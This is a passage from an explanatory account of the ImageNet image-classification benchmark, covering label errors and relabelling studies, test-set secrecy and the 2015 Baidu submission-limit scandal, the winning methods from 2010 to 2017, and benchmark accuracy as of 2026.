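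A test set this large can therefore separate entries less than one percentage point apart, which is a strength of the design. But the bootstrap accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from which images happened to be in the test set. Every round uses the same labels, so a wrong label is wrong in all 20,000 rounds and the interval gets no wider. Every round also draws on the same 100,000 photographs, so the interval does not apply to pictures from elsewhere. Finally, the interval covers only one trained program, and leaves out the slight change in score from training the same network again with a different random start.

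### Five guesses are too many and one is too few

Most photographs show only one listed object, so a program can use its spare answers to hedge. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that the list has exactly five kinds of turtle. They are hard to tell apart, but a program that recognises a turtle can name all five, and one of them will be correct. For classes like these, top-5 error hardly tests whether a program can tell one from another.

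Top-1 error can count a correct answer as wrong when an image contains several objects. One validation image labelled "picket fence" shows a groom and a woman in a gown in front of the fence, and both "groom" and "gown" count as errors.

Shankar and colleagues collected the top answers of 72 models published between 2012 and 2018 on some 40,000 images, half of them from the validation set. Three of the team spent three months judging each of the 182,597 different answers as correct or incorrect. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images, with an average of 2.3 labels on those images. Top-5 scoring thus allows about twice as many answers as there are correct labels on a typical image with more than one.

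They then scored each model by multi-label accuracy, the share of images on which its first answer is any one of the correct labels. The median model scored 8.9 percentage points higher on this measure than on top-1 accuracy (100% minus the top-1 error), and 7.4 points lower than on top-5 accuracy. These differences are around thirty times as large as the 0.26 points on either side of GoogLeNet's score. The ranking of the models changed little, so for the models of those years the choice of rule affected the scores much more than the ranking.

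According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on the validation set is nonetheless still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition in 2026. One likely reason is that top-5 error was so low by the last competition that it was hard to tell good models apart. Switching from top-5 to top-1 also removed the only protection a program had against an arbitrary choice of label.

### Rescoring with several valid labels

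In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues at Google Brain and DeepMind published the most influential attempt to keep the single answer and fix the labels instead, in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They built the new labels for the validation set as follows:

1. They used 19 models to propose labels for each image, always including the original label. On 256 images that five experts had labelled, a subset of six models covered 97.1% of the experts' labels with only 7.4 proposals per image on average, so they used those six.
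2. Where all six models agreed with the original label, they kept it without asking anyone. This left 24,889 of the 50,000 images.
3. Five people looked at each of the remaining images with up to eight proposed labels side by side, and answered yes, no or maybe for each label.
4. A statistical model combined the answers, giving more weight to people who seemed more reliable. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, since it often came from an expert website.

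The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no accepted label, so Beyer and colleagues left them out. A model's ReaL accuracy, short for "reassessed labels", is the share of the remaining images on which its first answer is among the accepted labels.

They sorted their models by accuracy on the original labels and compared the two measures. In the weaker half, a gain of one point on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points in ReaL accuracy. In the stronger half it went with only 0.51. Some of their figures show this directly:

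| Model | Accuracy on the original labels (%) | ReaL accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| The original labels, scored as if they were a model | 100.00 | 90.02 |

Most of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 carries over, but Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L shrinks from 0.83 points to 0.01. Both of these models also score higher than the original labels, which means that the best models had begun to agree with people more often than those labels did.

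BiT-L was one of the six models used to propose labels, so the people checking the images always saw its prediction as an option, which may have helped its score. This cannot explain the result for Noisy Student, which was not one of the six.

Like Tsipras and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues found that models learn which of several objects in an image is usually the labeled one, and they attributed part of the lost progress to this. Photographs of a desktop computer usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded label for 29.9% of the "desktop computer" images, but the Noisy Student model matched it for 71.1%.

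The effect also shows up in training. A ResNet-50 trained for 900 passes through the data instead of 90 had almost the same accuracy on the original labels (75.9% against 76.0%) but lower ReaL accuracy (81.6% against 82.5%). A researcher who looked only at the usual score would not have noticed that the longer training did damage.

This result is compatible with that of Shankar and colleagues, who found an almost perfectly linear relation between top-1 and multi-label accuracy in models from 2018 or earlier. BiT-L and Noisy Student are both from 2019, and Shankar and colleagues had warned that the relation might not last. Together, the two studies suggest that the original labels were good enough for comparing models for most of the decade and became less so at the top of the ranking around 2019.

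### What has followed

Even the corrected labels miss many valid answers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a manual review of every remaining mistake that a few top models made on images with several labels. According to the summary in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, nearly half of these apparent mistakes were valid answers, but about 40% of the errors were still obvious to people.

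Volkov and colleagues have rescored newer models on their own labels. They also tried a stricter test that restores the single correct answer. They cut each photograph into crops that contain exactly one labelled object with as much of its surroundings as possible, which gave 38,628 crops. Here is the accuracy of seven models under the three rules, in per cent:

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Single-object crops |
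|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 77.81 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | 77.28 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 76.67 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 | 78.87 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49 | 87.69 | 74.41 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82 | 88.43 | 77.95 |
| SigLIP | 84.87 | 87.86 | 77.34 |

The three SigLIP models learned to match pictures with text. Volkov and colleagues class the other four as supervised models, which learned from labelled images. On the new labels, SigLIP2-g and SigLIP2 both overtake EffNetV2, and on the crops SigLIP2-g overtakes all the other models. Multimodal models, which handle both text and images, gain even more from the new labels, around five to six points. The crops are a biased test, because the supervised models trained on whole photographs. The scores on the crops are also uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, by the same hand calculation as for GoogLeNet, so the order in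 the middle of that column means little. Still, the ranking now depends on the scoring rule more than Shankar and colleagues found for models up to 2018.

Researchers also have no common rule for photographs that contain nothing from the list. Beyer and colleagues and Volkov and colleagues exclude them, while Kisel and colleagues, in their study of multimodal models, count any answer to them as correct. Volkov and colleagues found 1,886 such images. With that many, a model that gets 88% of the other images right would score about half a point higher under Kisel and colleagues' rule, which is as large as the difference between many models ranked next to each other.

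The new labels have also been used to check harder tests that researchers later built from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a test of 10,980 difficult images, about half of them from ImageNet. The paper could match 5,646 of the images to the validation set. Beyer and colleagues' checkers had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of these, compared with 6% for the validation set as a whole. Good models keep getting a mislabelled photograph "wrong", which makes it look difficult, so selecting for difficulty also selects for bad labels. ImageNet-Hard does accept the classes from the 2020 relabelling as additional answers, but for 93% of the matched images the original label is still the only accepted answer.

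## Hidden test labels, submission limits and the annual competition

The organisers have kept the test labels secret for every edition except the first and built their annual routine around this secrecy. By the time the competition ended, however, many researchers were evaluating their models on the public validation set instead.

### Three ways to run a test

Russakovsky and colleagues considered three arrangements, following the organisers of PASCAL VOC:

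- **Release the test images and their labels.** Each team scores its own program.
- **Release the test images but not the labels.** Teams send in their answers, and the organisers score them.
- **Release neither.** Teams send in their software, and the organisers run it on images that no team has seen.

The organisers decided against releasing the test labels because doing so would leave too much room for overfitting, or fitting a program to the peculiarities of the test images. Running the entrants' software themselves was not feasible with test sets of 40,000 to 100,000 images. In 2014, for example, they would have had to get 123 entries from 36 teams working on their own machines. They therefore released the images and kept the labels private, as PASCAL VOC did.

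This arrangement has two weaknesses. Teams have the test images for weeks (82 days in 2012), so they could label some by hand. The number of images is probably the main protection, since sorting 100,000 photographs into 1,000 classes is a lot of work. The organisers also never see the programs, so they have to rely on each team's account of how it trained them.

The organisers published the 2010 test labels, but these labels are of limited use for a fresh test of newer programs because the list of classes has changed since.

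### One entry through the year

The organizers of the 2012 challenge opened registration on 29 May and released the training images, validation images and scoring software on 16 June (ImageNet, 2012). The software compares a text file of answers with the correct labels, so SuperVision, the team that entered AlexNet, could check its progress on the validation images as often as it liked. The organizers released the test images on 10 July.

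The submission server opened on 11 September. Each entry was a text file with up to five guesses for each of the 100,000 test images. The organisers extended the deadline to 30 September and sent participants preliminary results on 8 October. According to the ImageNet results page, SuperVision's best file got 15,315 images wrong, an error rate of 15.315%. The best file from any other team, ISI's, got 26,172 wrong.

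The workshop took place in Florence on 12 October. Fei-Fei Li gave an overview of the results, three teams spoke for 25 minutes each, with SuperVision last, and half an hour of discussion followed. Competitors therefore heard how SuperVision had won less than two weeks after the deadline, and had most of a year to use what they learned before the next deadline.

The organisers put the usual time between the release of the data and the deadline at about four months. Their timetables show that it was often shorter:

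| Edition | Data released | Deadline | Weeks to work | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 May | 30 August | 17 | 11 September |
| 2012 | 16 June | 30 September | 15 | 12 October |
| 2013 | 15 August | 15 November | 13 | 7 December |
| 2014 | 3 May | 15 August | 15 | 12 September |
| 2015 | 15 August | 13 November | 13 | 17 December |
| 2017 | 31 March | 30 June | 13 | 26 July |

The shorter periods probably did little harm to image classification. Its data did not change after 2012, so a team that had competed before could work on its program all year.

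### Rules for entries

The rules for the 2014 and later ImageNet challenges let a team submit results from up to five algorithms. Versions that differed only in their parameters counted as the same algorithm, a rule the organisers took from PASCAL VOC. It was meant to stop teams from submitting five settings of one program and keeping whichever happened to score best.

Separate algorithms are not always easy to tell from versions of one algorithm. Four of ISI's files in 2012, for example, could reasonably count as either. All four combined the scores of several classifiers, and they differed only in which scores the team added up and whether it weighted them. Their errors ranged from 26.2% to 27.0%.

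The rules on training data caused more argument. Russakovsky and colleagues write that from 2010 to 2013 programs could learn only from the images the organisers provided. The 2012 results do not quite fit this, because SuperVision's winning entry used extra training images from the wider ImageNet collection. The team's other entry, which used only the supplied data, had an error of 16.4% and would still have won by almost ten percentage points.

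It was also becoming unclear what counted as outside data. Researchers had begun to train programs on large pools of unlabelled pictures and reuse what the programs had learned for other tasks, and it was uncertain whether this broke the rule.

In 2014 the organisers split the competition into two tracks, as PASCAL VOC had done. Entries that used only the images and labels provided for their task went into the "provided data" track, and all others into the "external data" track. A network trained on the classification images therefore belonged in the provided data track for classification but in the external data track for object detection. From 2015 a team could use data from any of the challenge's tasks and stay in the provided data track.

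The tracks made comparisons fairer, since either a better method or more photographs can lower the error. But they depended on entrants declaring their data honestly, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected the rule to need further revision. One of their suggestions was to allow any publicly available features, whatever data they came from.

In 2014, teams could also choose between an "open" entry, which required them to reveal most details of their method, and a "closed" one, which required only an abstract. The organisers wanted to attract companies that could not disclose their algorithms, and to leave more workshop time for teams that could. But the workshop had been how methods spread between teams, and a closed entry could raise the best score without teaching the other teams much.

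### Submissions after the contest

After each year's contest, the organisers opened an automatic server where researchers could keep testing programs against the hidden labels. They limited each team to two submissions a week to discourage tuning on the test data. In a paper last revised on 30 January 2015, Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that they had "never had a problem with researchers abusing the system"; by then a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had been using the server for two months.

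On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around the limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts. On 2 June, it named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

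The organisers explained that extra submissions help a team in two ways:

- It can test many very similar programs and report the one that happens to do best on the test images, which gives a small but possibly significant advantage.
- It can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, when it should base those decisions on the training and validation images.

Baidu had reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, against a previous best of 4.82% from Google, according to a press report quoted in the forum post *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*. The difference is 240 images out of 100,000.

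Picking the luckiest version probably cannot explain the whole lead of 0.24 points. At an error of 4.58%, the standard deviation of a score on 100,000 images is about 0.066 percentage points. By a rough calculation, if 200 equally good programs made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest would look about 0.18 points better than it really was. Versions of a single program share most of their mistakes, so they would gain less. Using the test scores to steer the research could have added more, because each decision builds on the ones before it, but nobody can calculate how much from the published figures.

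The organisers told the team on 22 May that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The request covered localization and detection as well as classification, because the tasks share images. About 77% of the validation and test images for detection came from the 2012 classification and localization sets.

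Ren Wu, the lead researcher on Baidu's paper, at first defended the number of submissions. The rule on the server page was "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", which Wu read as a limit for each person. The paper had five authors, so by his count the team could have made about 260 submissions. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post by a machine learning practitioner, objects that such a rule would reward teams for recruiting more members, and that no other team seems to have read it that way.

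Wu's reading does not fit the organisers' figures either. Five people would have needed only five accounts, and the team used at least 30. Five people could have made at most 10 submissions a week, or 20 if the five days in March fell across two weeks, but the team made more than 40 in those five days.

In a message included in the second notice, Wu's team apologised for the "mistake" and said it had added a note to its paper. According to the blog post, the team later replaced the paper with an empty version, and Baidu dismissed Wu.

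### What a submission limit can do

The organisers responded mainly by promising to monitor the server more closely. A limit on submissions works only if they can tell who is submitting, but anyone could register for several accounts.

Later benchmarks have made such rules tighter and more explicit. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes leaderboards for programs that rank search results. Each group may make two submissions a month, only one of which may be a minor variation, such as a change of settings. The limit applies to the group, which rules out Wu's interpretation, and the organisers record every submission so they can see who submits often.

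A team that follows the rules can still learn a lot about a test set over time. Two submissions a week come to about 100 a year, so a team could have reached Baidu's total legitimately in about two years. Teams also learn from each other, and *MS MARCO* points out that when groups share code and adopt whatever did well, some of what they learn may apply only to that set of test questions.

This is a weakness of the classification task in particular, because its test images stayed the same, whereas the organisers replaced some of the object detection test images in 2015 and 2017. Limiting submissions slows the leak of information from a test set, but only new test images can make up for what has already leaked. Developers who test many private versions of a chatbot on a public leaderboard gain much the same advantages as Baidu did.

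### From the hidden test set to the public one

Image classification stopped being a separate competition in stages. In 2013 teams could still enter it on its own. In 2014 they had to submit a box around the object with each class name, though the box could be the whole image, and the organisers also ranked them on classification error. The rules for ImageNet (2015) removed the classification task on this dataset and defined the winner by localization error alone. Teams could still give the whole image as the box, and a classification error could still be computed for every entry. The winning classification error of 2.25% in 2017 comes from such entries.

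The blog post on the Baidu case suggests that the scandal probably contributed to the change. The organisers had already introduced the combined format in the 2014 rules, months before Baidu's first submission in the period they investigated, so the scandal cannot have started the change, but it may have made them more willing to complete it.

The final competition took place in 2017, ending the yearly deadline that had brought teams to the hidden test set. By then, many researchers were already using the validation set for their published results. *Ristretto* (2016), a thesis on reducing the computing resources that neural networks need, describes it as normal to train on the training set and test on the validation set, with the private test set used for the official competition score. In 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* used "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably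 for ImageNet because most papers had both developed and tested their models on the validation images.

The shift from the hidden test set to the validation set thus seems to have happened gradually during the last years of the competition, and the end of the contest only completed it. In spring 2015, a team at a large company still valued a score on the hidden test set enough to make 200 submissions. By 2019, researchers usually used the validation set.

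Some later works explain the change by saying that researchers have no test set to use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that ImageNet has a validation set but no test set. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* that the test set is unavailable and that all benchmarking therefore uses the validation images.

In July 2026 the ImageNet website still offered the evaluation server for the 2012 to 2017 test images, with the same limit of two submissions a week. The organisers had updated the test set in October 2019, two years after the last competition. Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page, from which many researchers download the data, mentions a patch for some corrupted test images. It also explains that, to get a score, a researcher must create an account on the ImageNet website, wait for an administrator to approve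 it, and then submit the results. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed standard form for describing AI tests, lists ImageNet as having a hidden test set of 100,000 images. This describes the design accurately, but a reader could easily take it to mean that published ImageNet scores come from those images.

Convenience is a more likely reason for the change. The validation labels and the scoring code are public, so a researcher can score a model in minutes, as often as necessary, without an account. A typical paper compares many versions of a model, and at two submissions a week a table of 20 results would take ten weeks. Once most papers report validation scores, a new model also needs one so that readers can compare it with the others.

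As a result, everyone has the images and the labels and each team scores itself, an arrangement that Russakovsky and colleagues had rejected. In one respect this is worse than Baidu's case, because nobody records how many times a team has tried. Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes such self-scoring as the general practice in machine learning. Researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had recommended locking them in a vault. Tests on newly collected photographs suggest that this distorted the ranking of models less than the organisers had reason to fear.

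## How error fell and what changed in image classification

The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. The decisive change in method came in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto won with AlexNet, a neural network trained on raw pixels. By 2014 nearly all teams used the same kind of network.

### The winning entries

The table gives each year's winning top-5 error, counting only entries trained on the data the organisers supplied. The figures for 2010 and for 2012 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2011 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning*, a talk by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015). The last three come from the results ImageNet published each year.

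| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC | 28.2% | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Hand-designed features, summarised as Fisher vectors, and a simple classifier |
| 2012 | SuperVision | 16.4% | AlexNet, a convolutional neural network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several large convolutional networks, averaged |
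| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | A deeper and wider network that examines the image at several scales |
| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft) | 3.57% | ResNet, a network with up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | A weighted combination of networks that others had designed |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | Squeeze-and-Excitation networks, which learn how much weight to give each of their features on a given image |

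With extra training images, SuperVision reached 15.3% and Clarifai 11.2%.

The error fell by about 30% a year on average, but unevenly. The largest drop in percentage points came in 2012, when the error fell by 9.4 points, or 36%. The winners of 2014 and 2015 cut the previous year's error by larger proportions, 43% and 46%. Comparisons up to 2012 are approximate because the organisers changed the class list in 2011 and again in 2012.

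After 2014 the leading teams were very close. In 2015 Microsoft's team made 3,567 mistakes on the 100,000 test images, and the runner-up, ReCeption, made 3,581. In 2016 the gap was 40 mistakes, according to ImageNet. At these error rates, the number of mistakes would vary by 50 to 60 from one random draw of test images to another, so luck could have decided either contest. The organisers closed the competition in 2017 because they considered the task solved. They planned a harder one on three-dimensional objects for 2018, but it never took place.

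### Features that people designed

A photograph reaches a program as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Two pictures of the same dog can have almost no numbers in common if the dog has moved or the light has changed. Before 2012, researchers dealt with this by writing procedures that turned the pixels into more stable measurements, called features. A typical entry had three stages:

1. **Describe small patches of the image.** The most common method, SIFT, divides a patch into 16 cells and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. Another, LBP, records which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than the pixel itself.
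2. **Combine the patches into one description of the photograph.** The Fisher vector, for example, starts from a statistical model of typical patches and records how the patches in this photograph differ from it. The University of Oxford's 2012 entry used models with 1,024 components and computed two Fisher vectors per photograph, one for SIFT and one for colour, with about 135,000 numbers each.
3. **Train a classifier for each class.** It multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the program answers with the five classes that score highest.

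Only the third stage learned from the labels. The classifier could not recover useful information that the first stage discarded. Standard SIFT ignores colour, for instance, so several teams added separate colour features. Much of the work in this period went into finding better measurements and better ways to combine them.

By 2012 this approach seemed to be nearing its limit. The best entry that used it that year, from a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. This may be partly because the organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which probably made the test harder.

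### What AlexNet did instead

AlexNet learned its features from the labelled photographs. It is a convolutional neural network. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each grid. Each later convolutional layer does the same with the previous layer's output, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. According to the team's abstract for ImageNet, the network had five convolutional layers, then three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, and 60 million weights in all.

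The weights start out random. For each photograph in a training batch, the network computes a probability for each of the 1,000 classes, and the training procedure then shifts every weight slightly to make the correct labels for that batch more probable. AlexNet went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards that had cost $500 each when they came out.

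A network with roughly 50 weights for every training photograph can easily memorise its data. The team took two main precautions against this. It trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, so the network rarely received exactly the same picture twice. It also used dropout, switching off a random half of the units in two of the last layers at each training step so that no unit could rely too much on particular others.

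The organisers' change of classes does not explain the improvement. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports that AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0% and a top-1 error of 37.5% on the 2010 test set. The 2010 winner had 28.2% and 47% on the same photographs. The labels of that test set were public by then, so this was not a blind test, but the top-5 result is close to the 16.4% the team scored on hidden labels in 2012.

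### What the other teams did next

Only six teams entered the classification task in 2012, and SuperVision was the only one to use a neural network. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 21 teams took part in the challenge over its first three years combined. In 2013 alone there were 24, most of them using convolutional networks, and in 2014 there were 36, almost all using them. Hand-designed features lasted a little longer in object detection. The University of Amsterdam won that task in 2013 with colour features it had designed, though it used a convolutional network to adjust the scores.

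Much of the later progress came from adding layers. AlexNet had 8, and the Oxford team's 2014 network had up to 19. At some point, simply stacking more layers stopped working because it made networks harder to train. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a plain network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on, so memorisation was not the cause.

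ResNet made it possible for the Microsoft team to train the 152 layers of its 2015 entry. Each block of layers in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so a block only has to learn a correction, and it can learn to output zero if no correction is needed.

Low error was common by 2017. Of that year's 38 entries that used only the supplied data, 29 had a classification error below 5%, which would have won in any year up to 2014.

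### Using the networks for other tasks

The networks were useful well beyond the 1,000 classes. Their early layers respond to features such as edges and textures, which matter in almost any task with images. Researchers could therefore take a network trained on the challenge's photographs, replace its last layer, and continue training it on a smaller dataset for a different task. They call the initial training pre-training and the later training fine-tuning.

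A well-known early example is R-CNN, a program for object detection from 2013. It picks out regions of a photograph that might contain an object and runs each one through a network pre-trained on the classification data. It scored 31.4% on the challenge's 2013 detection task, against 22.6% for that year's winner. The measure, mean average precision, is high when a program finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Pre-training alone was not enough, however. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) include a network from the OverFeat team that was also pre-trained on the classification data and scored only 19.4%.

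Russakovsky and colleagues report that adding the classification data raised NEC's detection score from 19.6% to 20.9% in 2013 and the University of Amsterdam's from 32.0% to 35.4% in 2014. Many detection teams were using the data by 2015. That year Microsoft took first place in all five main tracks of ImageNet and COCO, another image competition, with systems built on ResNet. In 2016 a team from the company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong found that its system for assigning a category to every pixel of a scene did better when it started from a deeper pre-trained network.

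Later work found that the exact design of the ImageNet data mattered less for pre-training than people had assumed. In 2016 Minyoung Huh, Pulkit Agrawal and Alexei Efros pre-trained AlexNet on reduced versions of the data. Halving the number of images per class, or merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, made the network only slightly worse at object detection. The fine distinctions between dog breeds, which were expensive to label, seem to have contributed little to its performance on other tasks.

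In 2019, Kaiming He, the lead author of ResNet, published a paper with Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár in which they trained detectors on COCO images from random weights. These detectors caught up with pre-trained ones if they trained for long enough, even with only a tenth of COCO's images. This suggests that pre-training on ImageNet mainly saved computing time for detection. It probably mattered more for tasks with only a few hundred or thousand labelled images, such as many medical ones, because that is too little data to train a network from random weights.

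### What caused the advance

The organisers credit the breakthroughs to the scale of the data, along with graphics processors and efficient software, and write that these advances "would never have been possible on a smaller scale". A story about Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team, supports the point about scale. In 2011 Hinton asked colleagues what would convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who doubted it, suggested the PASCAL VOC contest. Hinton thought its dataset was too small, so Malik suggested the ImageNet challenge.

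The opposing view is that neural networks were about to succeed anyway. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network of essentially the same design as AlexNet, but much smaller, to read handwritten digits in 1989. What had changed by 2012 was mostly hardware:

- In 2006 one group trained a convolutional network on a graphics processor four times as fast as on an ordinary one.
- In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, made the difference sixtyfold. Their network won four smaller image contests between May 2011 and September 2012, before the Toronto team submitted its entry.
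- Also in 2011, Microsoft researchers cut the word error rate on a standard test of recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5% with a deep network. Speech recognition therefore made the same switch without any help from ImageNet.

The 2012 results allow a rough test of these explanations. All six classification teams had the same 1.2 million training photographs, and the five that used hand-designed features had errors between 26% and 34%. So the data did not lower the error without a method that could use it. The method also depended on the hardware. If the sixtyfold difference applied to AlexNet too, its five to six days of training would have taken most of a year on ordinary processors, but the teams had only 15 weeks between the data release and the deadline.

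More data of the same kind also had a fairly small effect. Adding two networks first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, which has more than ten times as many images as the challenge's training set, lowered the Toronto team's error only from 16.4% to 15.3%. From 2012 to 2017 the supplied training set did not change, while the winning error fell to a seventh of its 2012 level. Better methods and more computing power must account for nearly all of that drop.

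Object detection is a useful comparison because its training set did grow. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the mean average precision of the University of Amsterdam's 2013 program rose from 22.6% to 26.3% when it was trained on the larger 2014 data, and that the university's improved 2014 program reached 32.0% on the same data. In that one case, the extra photographs added 3.7 points and a year of work on the method added 5.7.

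None of this shows that the competition was necessary. The ImageNet collection had existed since 2009, and anyone could have trained a large network on it and published the result. Given the progress in speech recognition, a similar success would probably have come within a few years. The particular photographs do not seem to have been essential either, since models rank in the same order on ImageNot, a dataset of similar size deliberately built with different classes and images.

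The competition more plausibly affected how quickly researchers accepted the result. Cireşan's network had already won contests on narrower problems, such as traffic signs and handwritten characters, but most vision researchers kept using their existing methods. In the ImageNet challenge, the Toronto team competed against leading groups that had each tuned their own systems using the older approach, and the organisers scored everyone on labels that no team had seen. Sceptics therefore could not easily say that the Toronto team had chosen a weak baseline or an unusually favourable test. At the conference where the organisers presented the results, LeCun called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Most teams had switched from the older approach by the next deadline, 13 months later.

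It therefore seems that the data and the hardware made the result possible and that the competition convinced people of it. Any estimate of how much time the competition saved is a guess, because we can't observe how the field would have developed without it.

### What the single number left out

The ranking depended on one average, which hid large differences between classes. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each class. It was 100% on 121 classes, such as "red fox", but only 59% on the hardest class. The hardest classes included "hook", "water bottle" and "velvet". Accuracy was 97.0% on natural objects and 92.8% on man-made ones. The overall score was therefore a poor guide for someone who wanted a program to recognise household objects.

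Critics also complained that the objects in the photographs were too large and too close to the centre. The organisers measured how often the box around an object in one photograph would also fit the object in another photograph of the same class, and found that it did 20.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for PASCAL VOC. They pointed out that the 562 hardest classes average the same 8.7%, so the challenge contains a test as hard as PASCAL VOC with many more classes. However, a program's score comes from all 1,000 classes, including the easier ones.

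The 2017 results also indicate how large the objects are. The winning classification team, WMW, did not try to locate objects and apparently returned the whole image as its box, as ImageNet's rules allowed. Its answers still counted as correctly located for 41% of the photographs. A box around the whole image counts only if the object's own box fills more than half of it, so the objects must be that large in about two photographs in five. Objects would usually fill much less of a photograph from a security camera or a robot.

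The score also did not measure speed, memory or the cost of training, so teams had no reason to care about them. Most top entries in the later years averaged the answers of several networks, which takes several times as much computing for a small gain. ResNeXt, the runner-up in 2016, lowered its error from 3.12% to 3.03% by using the validation images to adjust the weight given to each network in its average. That gain of 93 photographs was more than twice the margin by which it lost. Entering a competitive network also became so expensive that Nvidia and IBM offered teams up to 30 days of free computing in 2015.

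This narrowing may be a drawback of having a ranking that everyone follows. The same focus on one number helped persuade researchers to switch methods so quickly in 2012, but by 2016 it was rewarding work that had little value outside the contest.

### The categories for people

Another criticism concerned the ImageNet collection more than the challenge. ImageNet took 2,832 categories of people from WordNet, including slurs and judgements of character, and filled them with photographs of real people from the internet. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew wide attention to these categories with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied the labels to pictures visitors uploaded.

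The ImageNet team reviewed the categories around the same time and judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive. Of the other 1,239, it found that 1,081 do not describe anything visible (nothing in a photograph shows that someone is a philanthropist, for example), which left 158. In its 2021 update of the collection, the team removed 2,702 of the categories and kept 130. The procedure for collecting ImageNet had checked whether a photograph matched its category, but it evidently did too little to check whether the category was sensible to look for.

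The challenge was much less exposed, because only three of its 1,000 classes ("scuba diver", "groom" and "ballplayer") are kinds of people. But people appear in the background of many other photographs, and the people photographed had not agreed to be in a dataset. The team found faces in 243,198 images, 17% of the challenge's data, and released a version with the faces blurred. Networks trained on it were almost as accurate as those trained on the original images.

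### Where accuracy stands in 2026

The best models of 2019 had a top-1 accuracy of about 88% on the validation images, and Google's CoCa reached 91.0% in 2022. EVA-02, the strongest of the seven models that Volkov and colleagues compared in 2026, matched the original label on 91.3% of the photographs that show something from ImageNet's list of categories. The top score has hardly moved in four years, although models have improved greatly at other visual tasks.

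The labels explain most of this. Volkov and colleagues found 48,114 validation photographs that show at least one listed class, and the original label is correct for 43,964 of them, or 91.4%. A program that gave only correct answers could therefore score at most 91.4%, and only if it also guessed which object the organisers had recorded in all 15,279 photographs where several classes fit. EVA-02 is within a tenth of a point of this limit. It surely does not guess right every time, so it must be reproducing some of the wrong labels. A new model that scores 92% would probably be better at predicting ImageNet's labels than at recognising objects.

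The benchmark is still useful for comparing less accurate models. A researcher testing a new kind of layer, or a network small enough to run on a phone, can train two versions on the same 1.28 million photographs and compare them. Such networks typically score between 70% and 85%. In that range, most mistakes are the network's rather than errors in the labels, and a difference of two or three points is far larger than the sampling error. Researchers can also compare their results with thousands of earlier ones, and a training run that took the Toronto team most of a week takes a few hours or less on modern hardware.

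## What the comparison with human accuracy showed

When GoogLeNet won in 2014 with a top-5 error of 6.7%, nobody knew how well a person would do on the same test. The crowd workers' yes-or-no votes did not measure this, because the test required choosing from 1,000 classes, which is much harder. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that ran the challenge, took the test himself and had an error of 5.1%. Within six months, researchers at Microsoft and Google had reported lower error rates, and his score had become known as "human-level performance" on ImageNet.

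### One person and 1,500 photographs

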